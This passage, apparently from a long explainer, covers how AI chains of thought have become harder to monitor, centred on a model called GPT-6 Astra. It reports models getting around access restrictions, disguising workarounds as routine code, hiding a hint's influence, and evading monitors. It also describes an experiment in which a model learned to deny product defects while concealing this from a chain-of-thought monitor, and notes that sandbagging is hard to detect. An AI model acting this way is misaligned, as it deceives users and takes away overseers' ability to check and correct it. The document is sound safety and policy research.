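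Hiding the chain from the grader doesn't fully protect it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training on outputs alone can make chains less revealing, partly because the habit of writing safe-looking answers spreads to the chain, as Korbak and colleagues had warned. A safe-looking chain also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, because the answer follows from the text before it, so training rewards the two together. Redwood Research adds that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of old ones, which could pass on any damage. Redwood's reviewer thinks either of these may matter more than the small share of chains OpenAI graded by accident.

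### Astra's shorter chains

OpenAI tested Astra with the evaluations of Guan and colleagues and a few newer ones, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. The table compares Astra's scores with those of its predecessor, Sol.

| What the monitor could read | Astra's monitorability compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most chain lengths, with a smaller gap in longer chains |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
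| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the drop occurs because Astra writes so little reasoning. At medium effort, its chains are much shorter than Sol's and more of them are empty or nearly empty, so they often lack the evidence a monitor needs.

When OpenAI compared longer chains of the same length, the gap largely closed on three of the tests but not on two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion about the diagnosis shifted Astra's answers, but its chains gave what looked like an independent medical reason. The other concerned destructive actions. Astra's wording could also be vaguer than Sol's. When a coding task was impossible to do honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol said more plainly that it was getting around a rule. OpenAI says Astra's wording is consistent with more motivated reasoning but doesn't consider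 it proof of deliberate concealment.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models. Its testers could generally follow the raw text, but it contained more unclear phrases.

The better results from reading actions are partly real. Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the influence of a hint or the patient's opinion, an improvement on the 2025 models that mentioned hints in their chains but not in their answers. Other gains mean less, because on one test Astra was worse than Sol at hiding a violation, and on two more the monitor had misjudged Sol. OpenAI thinks actions would usually be enough to expose a highly destructive act, but a model that fails a test on purpose can look just like one that tries and fails.

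OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it behaved better than Sol. Some of the evidence depends on the same weakened chains. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain, so a model that wrote less about what it was doing could get fewer flags without behaving better. Tests that count actions are stronger evidence. When a warning or access restriction stood in the way of a task, Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%.

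### More control over the chain

In OpenAI's March 2026 tests, no model followed instructions about its chain of thought more than 15.4% of the time. Six months later, Astra could often follow them. This table shows how often three OpenAI models followed such instructions in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
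| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The comparison uses chains of similar length because short chains are easier to control, and Astra's are usually shorter. Astra kept its advantage for all eight kinds of instruction. When asked to alternate capital and small letters throughout a physics problem, GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain discussing whether to obey, then did not. Astra followed the rule from the first word and got the right answer. When Astra was asked to think about anything except a trivia question, its chain described sunlight on a wooden desk and had nothing to do with its answer, which was correct.

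AISI saw the same change in its own version of the test. Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra sometimes escaped detection when testers instructed it to, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. The company concludes that the risk may be largely limited to harmful tasks that a model can do without written reasoning. This limit offers less protection as models learn to do more without written reasoning.

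### What a model can do without writing

A model's no-CoT capability is what it can solve when it has to answer straight away. In the earlier bakery example, a model with enough of this capability gives the answer 7 without writing 96 or 42. The answer is correct, but a monitor has no steps to read.

To measure the capability, researchers have to stop the model from reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used prompts and restrictions on the output format to prevent 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, from writing any reasoning before they answered. The questions came from 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, tool use and other subjects. The study measured a question's difficulty by the average time a person would need to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. For some benchmarks, the researchers took these times from existing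 records or small trials, and for the rest they used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7.

AISI applied the same idea to Astra with problems from mathematics competitions. Sol could solve half of the problems that take people 3.6 minutes, while Astra could solve half of those that take 30.9 minutes. AISI warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's result. If the training data included some of the problems or their solutions, Astra could have recalled answers instead of working them out. AISI also had little time for the tests, and made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall.

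OpenAI saw the increase too, so contamination is unlikely to explain all of it. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more than earlier models, including tasks that required it to give a number immediately, with no room to work things out in the answer. OpenAI has no plans to offer this setting to customers, so outsiders will find the result hard to check. The AISI figure also covers only competition maths, and a model that can do half an hour's worth of algebra in one pass may not be able to plan half an hour of other work.

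The main argument for trusting chains of thought is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard tasks. Newer models can solve harder tasks without a chain of thought, so the argument now applies to fewer tasks. *Reasoning Theater* had shown a mild form of this problem in R1, whose chains on easy questions often kept discussing options after the answer was settled. Astra often leaves out that discussion.

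### Recurrent depth

Soon after Astra's release, reports that it used recurrent depth suggested a more specific explanation. In this design, also called a looped Transformer, the same text passes through some of the layers several times before the model writes the next token. In a hypothetical model with 40 layers, it could work like this:

1. The text passes through layers 1 to 10, which turn each token into a long list of numbers.
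2. Layers 11 to 30 process those numbers.
3. The output of layer 30 goes back into layer 11, and the same 20 layers process it again. The model does this once more, making three passes in all.
4. The result goes on through layers 31 to 40, which produce the probabilities for the next token.

The text has now been through 10 + 3 × 20 + 10 = 80 layers, so the model does more steps of computation for each token while storing only 40 layers. In the swapped-cups puzzle, for example, the extra passes would let the model combine more swaps before writing anything. The results of these passes exist only as numbers inside the network, so a person or model reading the chain sees one new token however many passes there were.

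Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that new designs might let models reason at length without words, and asked developers to measure and report monitorability. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both co-wrote that paper. Greenblatt was later among those who warned about Astra. A company that kept adding passes could move more of a model's reasoning out of the text, and its competitors might feel they had to follow. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that Pachocki had also warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored.

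Pachocki has also said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If that figure counts every pass through the loop, looping adds few sequential steps compared with a written chain of thought. Doubling the depth lets a model do about twice as many steps in a row before it writes a token, whereas a chain of 1,000 tokens lets it run a thousand times, with each run building on the text so far. On that reading, Astra would be far from a model that does all its long reasoning in internal numbers. Raschka, who wrote an explainer on looped models in September, also questioned whether looping had anything to do with the rumours that Astra was "hiding" its reasoning.

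But Pachocki's figure doesn't show whether the loop contributed to the jump from Sol to Astra. The comparison is with GPT-4, and Sol may be shallower than that. A modest increase in depth could also greatly increase what a model can do in one pass, since there is no reason to expect the two to grow in proportion.

Research on smaller models suggests that looping can reduce monitorability but doesn't necessarily do so. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) varied the number of passes within one family of looped models and found that more passes lowered monitorability on some tasks under stress tests. They found no sign that looped models were systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of the same size, number of layers or effective depth. If depth is the cause, an ordinary model with more layers would raise the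 same concern.

### Perplexity

A simpler explanation for the rise in no-CoT capability is that developers have become better at the first stage of training, in which a base model learns to predict text. They measure progress at this stage with perplexity, which shows how uncertain the model is, on average, about the next token of a text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the *N* tokens that actually appear the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, each based on the text before it, then

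> perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its perplexity is about 2.8, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower base-model perplexity can reliably do more without writing out their reasoning. This is what one would expect from the texts that base models learn from. People often write down a result without the working. If a web page gives the bakery problem followed only by "7 bags", a model can predict the 7 with confidence only by doing the arithmetic in a single pass. Training that lowers perplexity on many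 such pages therefore rewards silent calculation.

The evidence is mainly correlational, and models with lower perplexity also tend to differ in size, data and design. The finding is still awkward for developers, who can't easily give up lower perplexity to protect the chain of thought, because lowering it is the whole purpose of pretraining. draganover adds that changes in architecture, such as Astra's reported loop, can further increase what models can do without a chain of thought.

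### Testing the explanations

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and named three causes. Models have become much smarter without written reasoning, and better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. They also mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the chain of thought.

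In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tested several possible causes. Its authors included Pachocki and Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 position paper. The paper measured each cause's effect on no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, which it used as stand-ins for monitorability.

Lower perplexity and some changes in architecture increased what models could do without a chain of thought. This supports the perplexity explanation and leaves recurrent depth as a plausible cause. In Astra's system card, OpenAI had said it was quite confident that architecture did not explain the model's greater control over its chain of thought. That is compatible with the November result, which links architecture to capability without a chain of thought, not to control over one. OpenAI's researchers also think architecture had little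 effect on Astra's monitorability overall, but they have not published a comparison of Astra with and without the recurrent loop.

Reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models could both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The second possibility is consistent with Redwood Research's worry that new models inherit habits from old ones. OpenAI is fairly confident that direct grading of the chain put no significant pressure on Astra. GPT-5.5, which was also unaffected by the accident, had very little control over its chain, so OpenAI's models did not all gain control simply with time.

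With Astra, control over the chain of thought rose as reinforcement learning went on. In the March study, more of this training had gone with less control, which raised hopes that the training that made models good at reasoning would also keep their chains hard to manipulate. Together, the Astra result and the November finding mean that developers can't count on reinforcement learning to protect the chain, and it may do the opposite.

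Both results could be right if the effect depends on how much a model needs its chain of thought. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, the paper behind the March results, reports that models had slightly more control on easy tasks. It attributes this to models being able to solve those tasks without written reasoning, which left the text free to take any form. Better pretraining lets models solve more tasks this way. Reinforcement learning would then tie the text to the problem in a model that depends on its chain of thought, but in a model like Astra it could change the text without reducing the reward. OpenAI found that Astra's control increased along with its no-CoT capability, but nobody has yet shown that one caused the other.

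OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect, and both concern what a model can do more than what it usually does. The study shows what can raise these measures, but not how much each factor contributed to Astra's drop. It still predicts that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models get more intelligent.

### Other companies' models

Other companies' models gained this kind of control before OpenAI's did. In October 2026, Cheng wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, had more control over its chain than any current model, and that even weaker Gemini models had more than OpenAI's. Nobody had noticed when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, because the test didn't exist yet. Claude models also had more control than OpenAI's models before Astra. Anthropic's accidental grading is a possible reason, but this is only a guess until someone compares the same Claude model trained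 with and without the mistake.

The trend seems to go beyond one company. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) drew on the institute's tests of unreleased models and on other groups' reports, and concluded that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

A proper ranking of the companies isn't possible yet. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that every developer report how natural its models' chains are, how faithful they are, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much the chain improves detection. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reported all four. OpenAI's published record looks the worst partly because it has released detailed results about Astra.

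## 2025–2026: Proposals for keeping model reasoning readable

### Keeping rewards off the chain

Under the oldest proposal, developers would reward a model for its answers and actions, but never for what it writes in its chain of thought. Pachocki explains that training would then give the model no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. The rule can't make a model write down intentions it could act on without a chain of thought, but it should let people observe any ability the model gains from written reasoning.

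The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives similar advice. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) advises developers not to train chains to "look nice". The Forum also declines to recommend publishing chains, since outside readers would give companies a motive to tidy them up. The advice applies only "all else equal", and the Forum accepts that process supervision, which rewards good steps as well as good answers, might be the better choice even if it makes chains harder to monitor.

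A developer who follows the rule can still change the chain, because the effects of rewarding safe-looking answers can spread to it, and a new model can pick up habits from text that older models wrote. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which training on documents alone changed the chain. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on artificial documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Other documents described a monitor that read the model's chain, and said the model would be shut down if the monitor found it planning to conceal anything. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and the researchers applied no reward to the chain. After training, the model denied defects in 55.6% of the conversations that involved one, and a monitor reading its chains detected only 39.5% of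 those lies.

Real training data may have a similar effect. The blog post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* points out that this data may now contain many accounts of companies monitoring chains of thought.

### Rewarding informative chains

Ordinary training shapes a model's chain of thought only to help the model answer, so the chain may lack information that a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues propose adding a training stage that rewards chains for their mutual information with the output.

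Mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A good weather forecast has high mutual information with tomorrow's weather, while a forecast of rain every day has none. Here it measures how much the chain of thought helps predict the model's output, beyond what can be predicted from the question alone.

The model makes a group of attempts at each question, as in GRPO. The training program takes each output and calculates how probable the model would find it after its own chain, and after each of the other chains in the group. In the notation used earlier, attempt *i* earns

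> reward = [log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *q*, *c*ᵢ) − log(average of *p*(*a*ᵢ | *q*, *c*) over all chains *c* in the group)] ÷ length of *a*ᵢ

Suppose there are four chains and the output is a single token. Its probability is 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others, for an average of 0.3. The reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.98. If the chain were boilerplate that could introduce any answer, the output would be no more probable after it than after the others, and the reward would be log 1 = 0.

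This formula also gives a chain no reward if the model would produce the same output after any of the four, however clear the chain is. The method may therefore have the least effect on tasks that a model can do without written reasoning, where monitoring is already weakest.

The method caps the top quarter of rewards in each group at the same level, so training concentrates on the less informative chains. It is also meant to stop the model from inventing a code, such as starting every chain that leads to a cheat with the word "blue". Such chains would predict the output well, but a human reader would learn nothing from them. Training therefore penalises the model if its outputs after a given chain drift from those the original model would have given after the same chain.

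Training a model against a monitor is dangerous because the model learns what the monitor misses. This method uses neither a monitor nor labels of good and bad behaviour, so it doesn't teach the model what a monitor would miss. Anwar and colleagues think this makes evasion less likely, but they accept that no training objective can rule it out.

### What the training changed

They first tried the method on three models with damaged chains of thought, including the gpt-oss-120b that had learned to conceal defects and a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. The last column shows the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share that the monitor missed.

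| Model | Misbehaved, before → after | Monitor caught, before → after | Misbehaved unnoticed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, cheating on tests | 86.3% → 26.6% | 1.4% → 37.4% | 85% → 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b, denying defects | 55.6% → 24.5% | 39.5% → 93.1% | 34% → 2% |

Much of the improvement came from better behaviour. The Qwen model wrote working programs in 48.6% of attempts, up from 11.2%. When the model did cheat, the monitor still missed the cheating more than 60% of the time. Longer chains don't explain the gain, because the monitor caught 3.9% of the cheating by a version trained only to write equally long chains.

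The third model was a gpt-oss-120b whose chains the researchers had shortened with a length penalty. A language model rated how complete and readable the chains were before and after the new training. On graduate-level science questions, the training recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% on a broad exam and 24% on AIME problems. The abstract's claim of recovering "most or all of the lost monitorability" overstates the results for this model.

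Models with undamaged chains improved too. A monitor read part of a chain from a 7-billion-parameter model and predicted whether the reply to a harmful request would be safe. Its balanced accuracy rose by 5 to 11 points across three sets of requests, although the chains had become slightly shorter.

Training did not clearly reduce accuracy. The undamaged gpt-oss-120b went from 50.4% to 49.6% on the science questions and from 77.9% to 80.8% on the AIME. It also wrote more, averaging 115 sentences per science question instead of 71. The penalty on changed outputs seems essential, because without it the shortened model's science score fell from 44% to 27%.

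The repair training did not make chains of thought harder for a model to control. After adjusting for length, shortening the chains had roughly doubled how often gpt-oss-120b followed instructions about them, and the repair training left that rate about the same.

All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anwar and colleagues say more work is needed to test whether the gains persist with more training, under deliberate attempts at evasion, and as models become more capable without CoT. Training on long agent tasks would also take a lot of compute, since the method has to sample and score alternative continuations. A chain that predicts the output well may still be hard for a person to follow.

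### Scores, filings and limits

The Frontier Model Forum also wants developers to publish monitorability scores in their model cards and to use them when choosing designs. A company might turn down a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less readable. Shared tests would make these scores comparable. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test data, along with the code for calculating g-mean².

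A score is more informative when reported with a no-CoT result. Astra's system card includes AISI's results for the model, but *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* notes that the comparison leaves out Claude and Gemini.

The EU's code of practice doesn't seem to require the monitorability reports that the 2025 position paper requested, although Constantin writes that it turns this request into a filing to the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, under which their safety measures will often have to match the state of the art. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), these developers must send the AI Office a safety report, but transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning is just one of the measures they can use to reduce risk.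 On that reading, a company could file its report without a monitorability score.

Signing the code is also optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code. The overview lists August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission can start enforcing the rules by demanding information or access to models. Regulators could in principle use those powers to request unpublished test results.

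Other proposals would limit which models companies build. The Frontier Model Forum prefers designs that can do long reasoning only by writing it out, at least until researchers can learn as much from a network's internal activity as from the written reasoning. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI has said he would love the leading companies to commit never to train a large recurrent model, or any other model that people can't monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

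The effect of such a standard would depend heavily on its wording. A ban on loops would not cover an ordinary network with many more layers. A cap on the number of layers a model runs before producing each token would cover both designs, but not better pretraining, which also lets models do more without writing. A limit on test results would cover every cause, but it would depend on tests that OpenAI itself calls imperfect.

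OpenAI has announced its own limit but has not defined it. In Astra's system card, the company says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* calls the promise vague and asks OpenAI to name the limit. A numerical limit would matter soon, because AISI's no-CoT figure rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to a possibly inflated 30.9 minutes for Astra. Another increase by the same factor would bring it to more than four hours.

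### Relying less on the chain

If chains of thought keep getting less informative, developers will need other evidence. OpenAI concluded from Astra's results that it has to develop ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

One candidate is monitoring the network's internal activity, and simple methods for doing this already work on narrow questions. In the safety tests by Anwar and colleagues, a probe predicted unsafe replies from the original model's activity with a balanced accuracy of 69% to 74%, while the better of two monitors reading the text reached 64% to 68%. But researchers have to train a probe on labelled examples of what it should find, whereas someone reading a chain may notice a problem that nobody expected. The Frontier Model Forum said in January that methods based on internal activity could not yet match reading chains. An OpenAI employee who writes as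 "roon" predicts that they will work better than reading chains within a year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts it, and adds that they might do so only because chains had lost almost all their value.

Another approach trains a model to confess. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it broke any rules, and training rewards the report only for honesty. Pachocki lists confessions among the ideas OpenAI is actively pursuing, so they are still research. A grader needs some way to know what the model actually did, which is hardest when a confession would be most useful.

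Monitoring actions is the only alternative in wide use. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools for customers, which it says takes significant computing power. The monitoring system also reads Astra's chains of thought, so Forkast, a trade news site, overstates the change when it describes the industry as turning to action-only monitoring. Forkast considers that approach easier to measure but harder to trust. Actions alone also reveal little about sandbagging, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging in secret.

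### How much to give up for readable reasoning

OpenAI staff disagree about how much to rely on chains of thought. Joshua Achiam considers the effort to protect them worthwhile so far, but calls them too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety and opposes making human-readable reasoning a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replies that people shouldn't abandon a useful tool early just because it will eventually break, particularly when nothing can replace it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls the chain of thought the best current tool for safety. Achiam's warning is a good reason to invest in alternatives, but a weaker reason to give up readable chains now, since no alternative can yet do the same job.

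The performance lost by keeping chains of thought readable is uncertain. Anwar and colleagues improved chains with no clear loss of accuracy, but nobody has published how much performance Astra would lose without its recurrent loop, or how much more it could gain with a deeper one.

A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may fall behind competitors that don't. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that other developers might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and Forkast cites reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are exploring similar designs. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that companies will by default sacrifice too much monitorability, because much of the benefit of monitorability goes to others. Micah Carroll of OpenAI is more hopeful. He thinks agreeing on shared bounds should be in every company's interest, since nobody wants a very capable model that could do severe damage undetected.

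So far, there is limited evidence that voluntary rules work. Companies have mostly been careful not to apply rewards to chains of thought, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so by accident. About seven months before Astra's release, the Frontier Model Forum recommended designs that depend on written reasoning, but only "all else equal", which makes the recommendation almost impossible to break.

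Pachocki wants companies' safety commitments to become "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that more capable AI must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. The policy analyst Dean Ball favours laws requiring independent technical audits. He compares the dispute over Astra's design to arguing about a company's finances on social media instead of reading its audited accounts.

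A law requiring audits would be easier to defend than one setting a minimum monitorability score. Developers could train models to pass the official tests, and Anwar and colleagues warn that good results on one benchmark could create misplaced confidence in chains of thought that fail under other monitors. Auditors could instead examine a model's design and training records, and change their tests as models changed. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* supports audits of this kind but expresses doubt that governments have bodies able to carry them out, so it calls on companies to make explicit commitments in the meantime.
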